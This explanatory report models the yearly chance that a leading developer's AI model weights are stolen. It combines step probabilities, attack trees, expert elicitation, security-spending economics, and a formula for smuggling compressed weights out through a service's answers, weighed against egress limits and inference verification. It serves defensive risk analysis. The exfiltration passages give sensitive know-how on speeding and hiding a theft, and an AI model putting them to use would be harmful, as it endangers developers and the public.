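No theft of model weights from a leading developer has been confirmed, so analysts have no base rate, or record of how often such thefts happen. They can instead split a theft into steps, estimate the chance that each succeeds, and combine the estimates into a chance per year. Assumptions that are easy to overlook can make the result several times higher or lower. The inputs below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

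### One operation as a chain of steps

Suppose a thief who works over a network has to do three things.

| Step | Chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked | Share of all operations that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the developer's network | 30% | 30% |
| Gain access to the weights | 40% | 12% |
| Get the weights out | 50% | 6% |

The operation succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. In general, if an operation has *k* steps, its chance of success is

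*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the chance that a step works if all the earlier ones have. The condition matters. The 40% in the second row applies only to attackers who are already inside the network. Among all operations, including those that never get in, only 12% reach the weights. An analyst who put that 12% in the second row would count the first hurdle twice and get 1.8% instead of 6%.

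Conditional success rates also account for differences in skill. An attacker who has broken into a well-guarded network is probably better than average, and so more likely to manage the next step. Multiplying success rates that describe all attackers would therefore underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

No published source fills in the whole table. The formula that Brown and colleagues use covers only the last row. RAND's feasibility scores can't go into the chain unchanged, because RAND counts any progress towards the weights as a success.

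The analyst partly chooses the number of steps, and that choice affects the result. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a 60% chance of overall success, but if the analyst guesses 90% for each, an error too small for most experts to notice, the estimate falls to 35%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to limit this problem by leaving out steps that an attacker could skip and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers.

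They also warn against splitting an attack too finely. Experts who estimate a narrow step may each imagine a different way of carrying it out, so the combined figures may not describe any attack that could really happen. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the same work, reports that experts told the project's researchers narrow questions were easier to answer. The post leaves open whether this advantage remains once the answers are combined. For weight theft, three to six steps seems about right, since there are no incident data to support a finer split.

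### Many operations in a year

The earlier examples of repeated attempts all follow one formula. If *n* independent operations each succeed with probability *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* rounded to 5% and ten operations, this gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Twenty operations give 64%.

Nobody knows how many operations will occur in a year. If they arrive at random at an average of ten a year, the hazard rate of theft is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. This is close to the earlier answer, so the pattern of arrivals matters much less than the average number.

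Attackers also differ, so an analyst should give each class its own *n* and *q*.

| Attackers | Operations a year | Chance of success per operation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Crime syndicates | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| A leading state | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Any of these | 1,006 | | 37% |

In this example, the amateurs launch more than 99% of the operations but add less than one percentage point to the chance of theft in a year. A second state operation would raise that chance from 37% to 56%. The number of state operations is therefore one of the most important inputs, but also one of the hardest to observe.

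The two inputs also affect each other. If theft becomes easier, more groups may think it worth trying, so *n* rises with *q*. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit this link. A model that holds *n* fixed will understate how much a developer gains from better security, because it leaves out the attackers who would be deterred from trying.

### When operations share a weakness

The formula for repeated operations assumes that their outcomes are independent, which is rarely true when they all have the same target. Ten groups may attack through the same supplier or look for the same forgotten copy of the weights. Several may succeed if that weakness exists, but all may fail if it doesn't.

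Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has a serious weakness. If it does, each operation succeeds half the time, and if it doesn't, none succeeds. A single operation then has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of success, as before. But the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or just under 10%, compared with 40% for independent operations with the same *q*.

The average number of successful operations is 0.5 in both cases. With a shared weakness, the chance of at least one theft is 10% instead of 40%, but when thefts do happen, about five of the ten operations succeed. A bank that loses a similar sum to every fraud would lose the same amount on average in either case. For a developer, this difference matters a great deal, because the first stolen copy may do most of the damage.

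The gap grows over time. With ten operations a year for five years, the independent model gives a 92% chance of at least one theft. If the weakness either exists for the whole period or never does, the chance remains 10%. If the developer's systems change enough that each year brings a new, independent 10% chance of a weakness, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. An analyst estimating the risk over several years therefore has to decide how long weaknesses last, as well as how likely they are.

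A shared weakness also changes what we can infer from past attacks. If ten operations have failed, the chance that the weakness exists falls from 10% to about 0.01%. If one has succeeded, the weakness certainly exists, and the next operation has a 50% chance of success. In the independent model, the next operation has a 5% chance whatever has happened before. Real cases lie between the two models, because any attacker can use some weaknesses, but not others, such as an employee whom only one group has recruited.

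*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most existing AI risk models assume their inputs are independent. According to the paper, this assumption is rarely justified but understandable. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removed. For weight theft, a reasonable compromise would be to model one or two large shared causes, such as a flaw in common software, and treat the inputs as otherwise independent.

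### Attackers choose their route

Averaging over routes can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. An attack tree helps to avoid this. It is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the different ways to reach it on branches below. If an attacker needs every step on a branch, the analyst multiplies the steps' probabilities, as in the chain above. If any one branch is enough, the estimate depends on how the attacker chooses among them.

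Suppose the tree for stealing weights has three branches. A break-in over the network succeeds 6% of the time, a recruited employee 3%, and a search for a forgotten copy 15%.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success, one operation | At least one success in five independent operations |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a route at random | 8% | 34% |
| Always takes the best route | 15% | 56% |
| Tries all three routes every time | 22% | 72% |

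The first row averages the three routes, which is right only if attackers don't care which one they use. *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (2017) instead defines an organisation's risk as its greatest expected loss over all the strategies open to the attacker. This is a good rule for a well-informed attacker. It may overstate the danger from one who can't tell which route is weakest, but a capable state would probably spend months finding out.

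Murray and colleagues call the second row a "CHOICE" and the third an "OR". In their example of a CHOICE, an attacker can send data out through a covert network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but can't switch methods after picking one because of the risk of exposure. A thief who has months to spare and hasn't been detected is closer to an OR, because they have more room to try another method.

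The figures for five operations also assume that the operations succeed or fail independently. If the 15% for a forgotten copy combines a 30% chance that such a copy exists with a 50% chance that each search finds it, the chance that at least one of five searches succeeds is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 29%, not 56%. Accounting for the attacker's choice of the weakest route raises the estimate, while accounting for the weakness shared by all five operations lowers it. Correcting only one of these errors could therefore leave the estimate further from the truth than correcting neither.

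A tree can include only the routes its author thought of. Modellers can add a term to represent all the routes they missed, called a "leak" term (unrelated to leaked weights), but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues note that many current models may work as lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

### The December 2025 methodology

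*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is the most detailed published attempt to turn such pieces into a complete method for AI risk. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. It defines risk as

risk = frequency × probability of success × harm

and splits frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. If four groups each make five attempts, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is 4 × 5 × 0.05 × $2 million = $2 million a year.

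The method has six steps. The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. They then break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. Next, they estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible. To account for the help that attackers get from AI, they choose tests that measure an AI system's abilities, ask experts how each level of ability would change the estimates, and combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

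The same team applied the method in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks by crime syndicates and sabotage of infrastructure by states. To list the steps of each attack, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and sending data out. They decided against drawing a full attack tree because a tree for one network would not represent other targets, data on specific networks are sparse, and experts might have had to estimate an unmanageable number of branches.

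None of the nine models covers the theft of AI weights. The closest is an espionage scenario in which an OC5 attacker steals data from a target of interest to states. But that model is about what attackers could do with AI's help, and the target need not be an AI company. The same is true of the approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). So the method has not been used to estimate how likely a closed model is to leak.

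The method could be applied to weight theft, up to a point. The attacker might be a leading state, the target a developer's inference servers and the first step a break-in at a supplier. The tactics would be much the same as in other thefts of data. But the third step of the method would be much harder, because there is no record of weight thefts comparable to the one ransomware groups leave by attacking thousands of companies. Even for ordinary cybercrime, Murray and colleagues found that good figures for failed attempts are rare, because attackers mostly reveal their successes and victims often keep quiet.

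The harm term would also need to change. Multiplying the number of successful attacks by the harm of each makes sense for ransomware, because each new victim adds to the total money lost. But a second theft of the same model may add little harm, or a lot if the second thief publishes it. It would be better to estimate the chance of at least one theft by each kind of thief, which the method can also do, and consider the harm from each kind separately.

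### Asking experts

Because there are few data, the estimates have to come from people. In formal expert elicitation, an organiser asks specialists for numbers in a way meant to reduce common errors of judgement. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first works alone and, for every input, gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies between the two extremes. The group then discusses the results, and each expert answers again privately, without having to agree with the others.

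The process is slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study covered one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies. The model had ten inputs, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per person. The team skipped inputs already at 85% or more without AI, since AI could not raise them much.

The answers revealed two problems that would also affect a model of weight theft. The first is that experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. But the disagreement suggests that *n* will be harder to estimate than *q*.

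The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The team scored how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed this rule, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A narrow range from one of these experts is therefore weak evidence that the answer is well known.

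Murray and colleagues also tried language models in place of experts. On average, the models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts', but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows the true probabilities or quantities, so agreement with the experts does not show that the models are right.

In another test, the team checked whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They deliberately changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and gave the model to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the expert knew that some values might be false, and two of the objections were only that the figures seemed a little high. For one step, the original figure was 50%, the false one was 85%, and the expert suggested about 60%. A reviewer of a weight-theft model would have less experience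 of real cases.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

A Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the final answer. A computer draws one value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is and which inputs affect it most.

The way the simulation combines experts' estimates can change the answer. Suppose two experts estimate the three steps of the chain. One is worried and gives 50%, 60% and 80%, so the whole operation has a 24% chance of success. The other is confident and gives 10%, 20% and 20%, so the chance is 0.4%. Their averages for the three steps are the same 30%, 40% and 50% used earlier.

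| How the analyst combines the experts | Average chance, one operation | Average chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the two at every step | 6% | 46% |
| Draws each step from either expert at random | 6% | 35% |
| Follows one expert through the whole chain | 12% | 49% |

Averaging the experts' figures first hides their disagreement. Drawing a figure for each step separately keeps some of it, but mixes one expert's view of the network with the other's view of the servers. Murray and colleagues follow one expert at a time through all the steps, as in the last row. An expert who thinks a developer's defences are weak will probably give high figures at every step, and this method preserves that pattern. It also doubles the estimate for a single operation.

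The second row gives a lower figure for ten operations than the first because uncertainty about *q* links the operations, much as a shared weakness did. We don't know the true success rate, but it is the same for all ten. Any single average is a poor summary here. The worried expert's figures imply a 94% chance of theft over ten operations and the confident expert's imply 4%, so neither expert believed the average of 49%.

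For quantities with no natural limit, the team used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an expert expects two operations a year, with a range of one to 30, the average is 6.5. If the highest value is six instead, the average falls to 2.5, even though the best guess is still two. Similarly, the estimated risk in the espionage model fell when attackers gained access to AI, partly because the language models that stood in for experts gave narrower ranges than the original ones, which removed the worst cases.

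A Bayesian network can represent causes that several steps or operations share. Each event is a point in a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and each point has a probability for every combination of its causes. The example of a shared weakness above is a small network, with one cause and ten operations that depend on it. Larger networks soon become hard to fill in, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities unless the modeller makes simplifying assumptions.

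Analysts can also update such a model as new evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that Bayesian methods allow this by treating an expert's probability as a degree of belief. Suppose an expert thinks 5% of operations succeed, and is about as confident as if one of 20 earlier operations had worked. If a hired team then makes 20 attempts and all of them fail, the estimate falls to one in 40, or 2.5%. If one attempt succeeds, the estimate stays at 5%, or two in 40.

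Simulation cannot show that a model's structure is right. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that models of catastrophic AI risk have no such record. They suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they agree, especially on which defences help most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A model of weight theft would need at least as much caution, because it would have even less data behind it.

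### How much security is worth buying

A developer can change the probabilities by spending money. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, an attack on the unprotected information succeeds with probability *v*. The potential loss *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs. If the company spends *z*, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), so its net gain is

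[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of *S*, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing.

Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if someone stole its model, an attack is certain, and the attack has a 40% chance of success. The expected loss is $400 million, so the developer should spend at most $147 million on protection. The best amount within this limit depends on how much the spending lowers the attacker's chance of success. Suppose $50 million halves that chance and $150 million cuts it to a quarter of its original value, following *S* = *v* / (*z*/50 + 1), where *v* is the original chance, *z* is the spending in millions of dollars, and *S* is the resulting chance. The best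 amount is then about $91 million, which lowers the attacker's chance to 14%. Any further protection would cost more than it saves in expected losses.

It also isn't always best to spend more on the most vulnerable information. In one of the two families, extremely vulnerable information costs too much to protect. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the sale that keeping it secret isn't worth the expense. A research method that hundreds of employees can explain from memory may be similar, and the money may be better spent protecting weights stored on a limited number of servers.

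The 37% limit assumes that each additional dollar helps, though less than the one before, and that there are no large fixed costs. But important protections for weights, such as new hardware or an isolated data centre, may do nothing until the developer has paid for them in full. Later work extended the limit to more families of *S*, but found that relaxing one of the original conditions can make it worth spending almost the full expected loss.

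Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. They therefore exclude catastrophic losses, and they say that their model is not meant for national or public assets. Weights that could help someone carry out a major attack might be a national or public asset, and their theft might be catastrophic. The model also covers only a single period and one threat, whose likelihood the company can't change, so attackers in it never give up or look for another way in.

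### When the attacker responds

In a later version of the model that lets the attacker respond, the defender should often spend much more than the original model suggests. A leader-follower game shows why the response matters. The defender first chooses how to protect the weights, then the attacker sees those choices, at least roughly, and picks the best reply. The defender should therefore judge each plan by how the attacker would respond to it.

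Suppose attackers can steal a developer's weights in two ways, over the network or through an employee. Without protection, a network attack succeeds 40% of the time and an attack through an employee 20%. The developer has a fixed security budget. Spending a fraction of it on one route cuts the attacker's chance of success on that route by the same fraction, so spending all of it blocks the route completely.

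| Share of budget spent on the network | Network attack succeeds | Employee attack succeeds | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Half | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Two thirds | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| All | 0% | 20% | 20% |

If every past thief used the network, a defender relying on a model based on past attacks might spend the whole budget there. Attackers would then turn to employees and succeed 20% of the time, although the model would predict no more thefts. The best plan makes both routes equally unattractive, which lowers the success rate to 13%.

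Better security may also deter an attack. If the model is worth $100 million to a criminal group and the attack costs $15 million, the group gains on average when its chance of success is 20% and loses when it is 13%. A small improvement in security could therefore end that threat. A state that values the model at $1 billion would attack in both cases, which is another reason to give each class of attacker its own *n* and *q*.

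Real defenders don't know what a theft is worth to each attacker, so *Insider threat modeling* (2019) has the defender describe a range of possible attackers, including how likely each one thinks getting caught is. A simulation then draws many attackers from this range and counts how often each kind of attack would be the attacker's best choice. In the paper's example, monitoring for unusual behaviour and tracking where data has gone scored 8.8 on the defender's scale of overall benefit. Security measures with staff training scored −10.65, and random audits −48.22. The ranking follows from the defender's guesses, including that insiders fear monitoring most and random audits least, so a developer would need to check it before relying on it.

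Game models also need an estimate of the attacker's gain, which may be quite different from the defender's loss. *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* treats the two as equal. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) does so in an example where a business rival attacks a company's website to take its customers. That assumption could be roughly right for a competitor that steals a model and sells the same service. But an intelligence agency might gain a great deal from a model without taking any of the developer's customers. An analyst who estimated the agency's motive from the developer's lost sales could wrongly conclude that it would not attempt the theft.

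### A loss that nobody can undo

Most companies can recover from a cyberattack, at least partly, by replacing stolen passwords, restoring files from backups and repaying customers for fraud. They can also learn from the first incident and prevent the next. In the earlier example, a weakness exists with 10% probability and lets half of ten operations succeed. If each success costs the company a fixed sum, repairing the weakness after the first one cuts the expected number of losses from 0.5 to 0.1. For a developer whose main loss comes with the first stolen copy, the same repair comes too late to prevent most of the damage. Security installed before a theft is therefore worth much more to such a developer than a promise to respond well afterwards.

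A developer can also choose when to deploy a model widely. If better protection will be ready in a year, it could keep its most dangerous model on a few isolated machines until then, instead of copying it to servers around the world. Gordon and Loeb's model has only one period, so it can't show the value of waiting. Waiting loses sales, and its benefit may be smaller if newer models overtake this one and make its theft less dangerous. But a developer that waits can still release the model more widely later, whereas it can't take back a stolen copy.

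A second theft can also matter even though the first is irreversible. Gordon and Loeb consider two independent threats to the same information. One occurs with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.9, and each succeeds 10% of the time if it occurs. They calculate a 16.3% chance of a loss, slightly less than the 17% from adding the two risks, because they assume the company can suffer the loss only once. Weights don't quite fit this assumption, because if a state steals a model and keeps it secret, the developer still has a strong reason to stop a criminal group that would sell it to anyone.

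The developer's own accounts leave out much of the harm. Farrow (2016) explains in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that the model and its extensions count only the firm's losses. For a stolen AI model, these would include lost sales and damage to the company's reputation, but not any harm the thief did to other people with the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely.

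In the earlier example, a developer that stood to lose $1 billion spent $91 million and left the attacker a 14% chance. If the theft would also cost the public $9 billion, the best spending for society as a whole would be about $397 million, which would leave the attacker a 4.5% chance. This is a rough estimate, and a public loss this large stretches the model beyond its intended use. The developer has no financial reason to spend the extra $306 million unless the law requires it or makes the company pay for the public's losses. To set the right requirement, a government would need its own estimate of those losses, and nobody has a reliable one.

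## How file size and network limits slow a theft

The last step of a theft over a network is to get the weights out unnoticed. The thief's chance of success depends on how long this takes, and Brown and colleagues published a formula for that time. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, by Brown and Mazeika, proposed a first version in 2024, and many of the formula's inputs still describe a service like the ChatGPT of that year.

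### The formula and its inputs

The thief in this model can't just upload the file. The server's connection is only as fast as its customers need, and the defender inspects outgoing traffic to make sure that it looks like ordinary answers. The thief therefore opens accounts with the service and smuggles out a little of the file in each answer they receive. The number of days this takes is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

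and the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table gives the inputs for a service that sends only text.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | Size of the full file | 2.88 × 10¹³ bits (3.6 terabytes) | 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, an assumption about a model like GPT-4 |
| *c* | Fraction of the file left after compression | 1 (none) or 1/32 | Experiments on small models |
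| *E* | Data the service sends each user per day | 240,000 bits | Ten pages of text |
| *N* | Accounts the thief uses each day | 200,000 | 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users |
| *s* | Share of that data that can carry stolen material | 0.1 | Earlier research on hidden messages |
| *p* | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 | A guess, which the paper calls "highly situational" |

With these values, the thief can copy out 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. Stealing the uncompressed file takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and has about a 0.2% chance of success. If the thief shrinks the file to 1/32 of its size, the theft takes 187.5 days and the chance of success rises to 83%. But if the daily chance of detection is 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance of stealing the compressed file falls to about 15%.

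The result therefore depends heavily on *p*, for which there are almost no data. At 0.1% a day, an intruder would stay hidden for 1,000 days on average. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about 14 months. If that were the average, *p* would be about 0.24%, and the compressed theft would succeed 64% of the time. But this is a single, famous case, and those hackers were not trying to move terabytes through one company's servers.

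The assumed daily output is a little easier to check. Ten pages a day is 5,000 words, so 100 million users would receive 500 billion words a day. Brown and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman that put OpenAI's total output at about 100 billion words a day. With that lower figure, the compressed theft would take 937.5 days and succeed 39% of the time. Use of these services has probably grown a lot since, so ten pages may be closer to the truth now than it was then.

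The thief's accounts would have to receive a billion words a day between them. The larger of Alibaba's alleged distillation campaigns may have received that much from Claude. It involved about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which would come to about a billion words if the answers averaged 600 words. Anthropic noticed that campaign, but a developer that noticed a thief's accounts might ban them as distillers without realising what they were collecting or finding the intruder on its server.

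The formula is also very sensitive to what the service sends. The next table keeps the other inputs the same and adds one kind of output at a time.

| What the average user receives each day | Full file | File at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

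A single image per user per day shortens the theft by a factor of 51, more than the 32-fold compression does. These figures assume that images and video can carry as large a share of stolen data as text, and that the server holding the weights is closely connected to the machines that send the images. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's server from those machines, so that it has only as much bandwidth as its text requires.

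A daily chance of detection is little use for modelling a seven-minute theft, which the defender would have to block automatically. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) treats such thefts as a separate case, and gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. Other thefts, such as the 6,000-day one, are so slow that the model would be out of date before the thief had all of it, so even a thief who was certain to succeed would have little reason to start.

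### How far a thief can shrink the file

Developers compress their models, often to half or a quarter of full size, to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work as it is. It only has to contain enough to rebuild a working model later, with some more training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models. They shrank one with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 14, which they round to 16. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the original. The shrunken model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A thief could therefore send a far smaller file with little loss in the model's performance.

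The 32-fold compression in the main example is harder to justify. At the nearest level tested, about 28-fold, the same model's score fell to 48.4%. Guessing would get about 25%, so the model lost roughly a quarter of its advantage over guessing. A second model, with 7 billion weights, lost about half at only 11-fold compression, though it had a twentieth as much retraining. The paper reasonably calls 32-fold an extreme level at which performance is still "nontrivial", but a thief who used it might end up with a noticeably worse model than the one the developer sells.

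Larger models may be easier to compress. Brown and colleagues found that compression caused smaller errors in the weights of larger models, and they suggest that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights might be compressible 160-fold. But they did not run their full set of ability tests on that model. The largest model that they did run the full set on has about 1/250 as many weights as the model in the formula, so the value of *c* for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

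| Fraction of the file sent | Days needed | Success if *p* = 0.1% | Success if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6,000 | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1/4 | 1,500 | 22% | Almost 0% |
| 1/16 | 375 | 69% | 2% |
| 1/32 | 187.5 | 83% | 15% |
| 1/100 | 60 | 94% | 55% |

The second row is probably the fairest starting point, because the weights may already be stored on the server at a quarter of full size. At the lower detection rate, compression designed for theft then raises the chance of success from 22% to 83%. That is a large increase, but proportionally much smaller than the rise from 0.2%.

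The formula multiplies its six inputs, so their errors multiply too. If each input could be too high or too low by a factor of three, independently of the others, the equivalent margin for *p* × *T*, which determines the chance of success, is a factor of about 15. For the compressed theft, the chance of success could then be anywhere from 6% to 99%. The formula is much better at showing how a change in one input affects the result than at estimating the result itself.

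### When speed attracts attention

In the formula, a thief who doubles the rate of theft halves the time needed and faces the same daily risk of detection, so going faster always lowers the total risk. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of a constant *p*, but they do not work out what would change if the daily risk rose with speed. The extension below does so with a little algebra.

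Let *S* be the size of the compressed file, *v* the amount stolen per day and *h* the hazard rate of detection. The theft takes *S*/*v* days, so the chance of success is

e^(−*h* × *S*/*v*)

If the hazard is proportional to speed, then *h* = *av* for some constant *a*. The *v* cancels, so the chance of success is e^(−*aS*), which depends only on the size of the file. A slower thief is harder to spot on any given day but has to stay hidden for more days, and the two effects balance exactly.

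A thief also runs some risk just by being in the system, because a routine audit or a software update might expose the break-in however little data is moving. If this constant risk is *b*, then *h* = *b* + *av*, and the chance of success is e^(−*aS* − *bS*/*v*). Going faster helps again because it shortens the exposure to *b*, but even an instant theft can't have a chance of success above e^(−*aS*).

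The rate of detection might also rise faster than speed, since a small addition to normal traffic could be lost in the daily fluctuations while a large one would stand out. If *h* = *b* + *av*², the thief is least likely to be caught at the speed √(*b*/*a*), which balances the risk of spending longer on the server against the risk of attracting attention with more traffic.

The next table applies these rules to the compressed text-only theft. Each rule is set to give a daily risk of 0.1% at the paper's speed of 600 megabytes a day.

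| How the daily risk depends on speed | A tenth of the speed | The paper's speed | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15% | 83% | 98% |
| Proportional to speed | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Half constant, half proportional | 36% | 83% | 90% |
| Half constant, half rising with the square of speed | 39% | 83% | 39% |

All four rules give the same result at the speed for which they were set, but widely different results at other speeds. A developer would therefore need to measure how often its monitoring catches test thefts at different speeds. No developer appears to have published such measurements.

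Compression helps the thief under every rule, because *S* appears in every exponent. But the model leaves out the risk that the defender will notice the computing work needed to compress the file on the compromised servers, even if the outgoing traffic looks normal.

### Limits on outgoing data

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) pointed out that a developer could cap the total data leaving its servers and still run its service, if the model weights are large enough compared with the answers that customers receive. This cap, known as an egress limit, would slow the theft of the weights even if the thief had taken over the servers completely. Most stolen data, such as a company's emails or source code, is too small to protect this way. A hacker can take it in minutes, and a limit low enough to prevent this would also stop ordinary work.

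How well a traffic cap works depends on the file's size relative to the permitted traffic. With the inputs above, 100 million users receive 3 terabytes of text a day and the full file is 3.6 terabytes, so a thief who could use all of the permitted traffic would need only 1.2 days. The estimate rises to 6,000 days because it assumes that the thief controls 0.2% of the traffic and can use only a tenth of that. A cap set at the level of normal traffic therefore also needs traffic inspection, which keeps *s* low, and checks on who holds the accounts, which keep *N* low.

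Popular services also need higher caps. In the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one commenter imagined a 0.64-terabyte model that leaks 128 bytes in every session. The theft would take about 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five and a half months at a billion. If a developer's traffic grows faster than its models, it loses some of this protection every year even if its security stays the same.

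Anthropic has used such limits since May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a "preliminary" version that restricts the flow of data out of the environments where weights are kept, so that security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, which implies they were not yet low enough. In its fuller report on these measures, Anthropic called this control more experimental than the others, but said that because of it, the company had already had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. A year later, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still listed these limits first among its notable protections. It has not published the limits themselves, so outsiders cannot put them into the formula.

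How much a cap helps also depends on the speed rules above. If detection is proportional to speed, a cap that makes the thief ten times slower also makes the thief a tenth as likely to be noticed on any given day, so the chance of success stays at 83%. The cap still helps, because a model stolen over five years is worth less than one stolen over six months. But to raise the chance of catching the thief, the developer needs ways of finding intruders that don't depend on traffic, such as regular audits and rebuilding servers from clean copies.

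The strictest network limit is no connection at all. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less work on the physical security that should go with isolated environments.

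### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A developer can also make *s* smaller by checking that each answer is one the model would have given. A language model usually chooses each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. The computer generates these choices from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the seed, the prompt and the same model can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. If a thief has altered the answer to carry stolen data, it won't match the repeated one.

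Rinberg and colleagues propose that the developer log the prompt, answer and seed for every request, and that a separate, better-protected server re-run a random sample. Checking an answer is faster than writing it, because a computer can check all the tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, checking about 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

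Even when no one is hiding data in the answers, running the same prompt twice doesn't always give the same answer. Chips round their calculations slightly differently from one run to the next, and when two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. On a Llama model that the team ran itself, they diverged at 0.2%. The checker has to tolerate these differences, so a careful thief can still hide a little data among them.

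The team estimated how much room this leaves a thief, using 500 prompts from real conversations and four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, a thief trying to avoid being flagged could use less than 0.5% of the text's full capacity, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. This is a worst-case limit, and the team expects real thieves to manage less.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent or ambiguous. The abstract puts the rate of false alarms per token below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. In an answer of 500 tokens, the first rate would mean up to five false alarms, while the second would mean about one in every 20 such answers. The paper also says the checks would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, over a connection that carries "1000Gb" a day. That is right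 if "Gb" means gigabytes. If it has its usual meaning of gigabits, the theft would take eight days without the checks and 1,600 with them.

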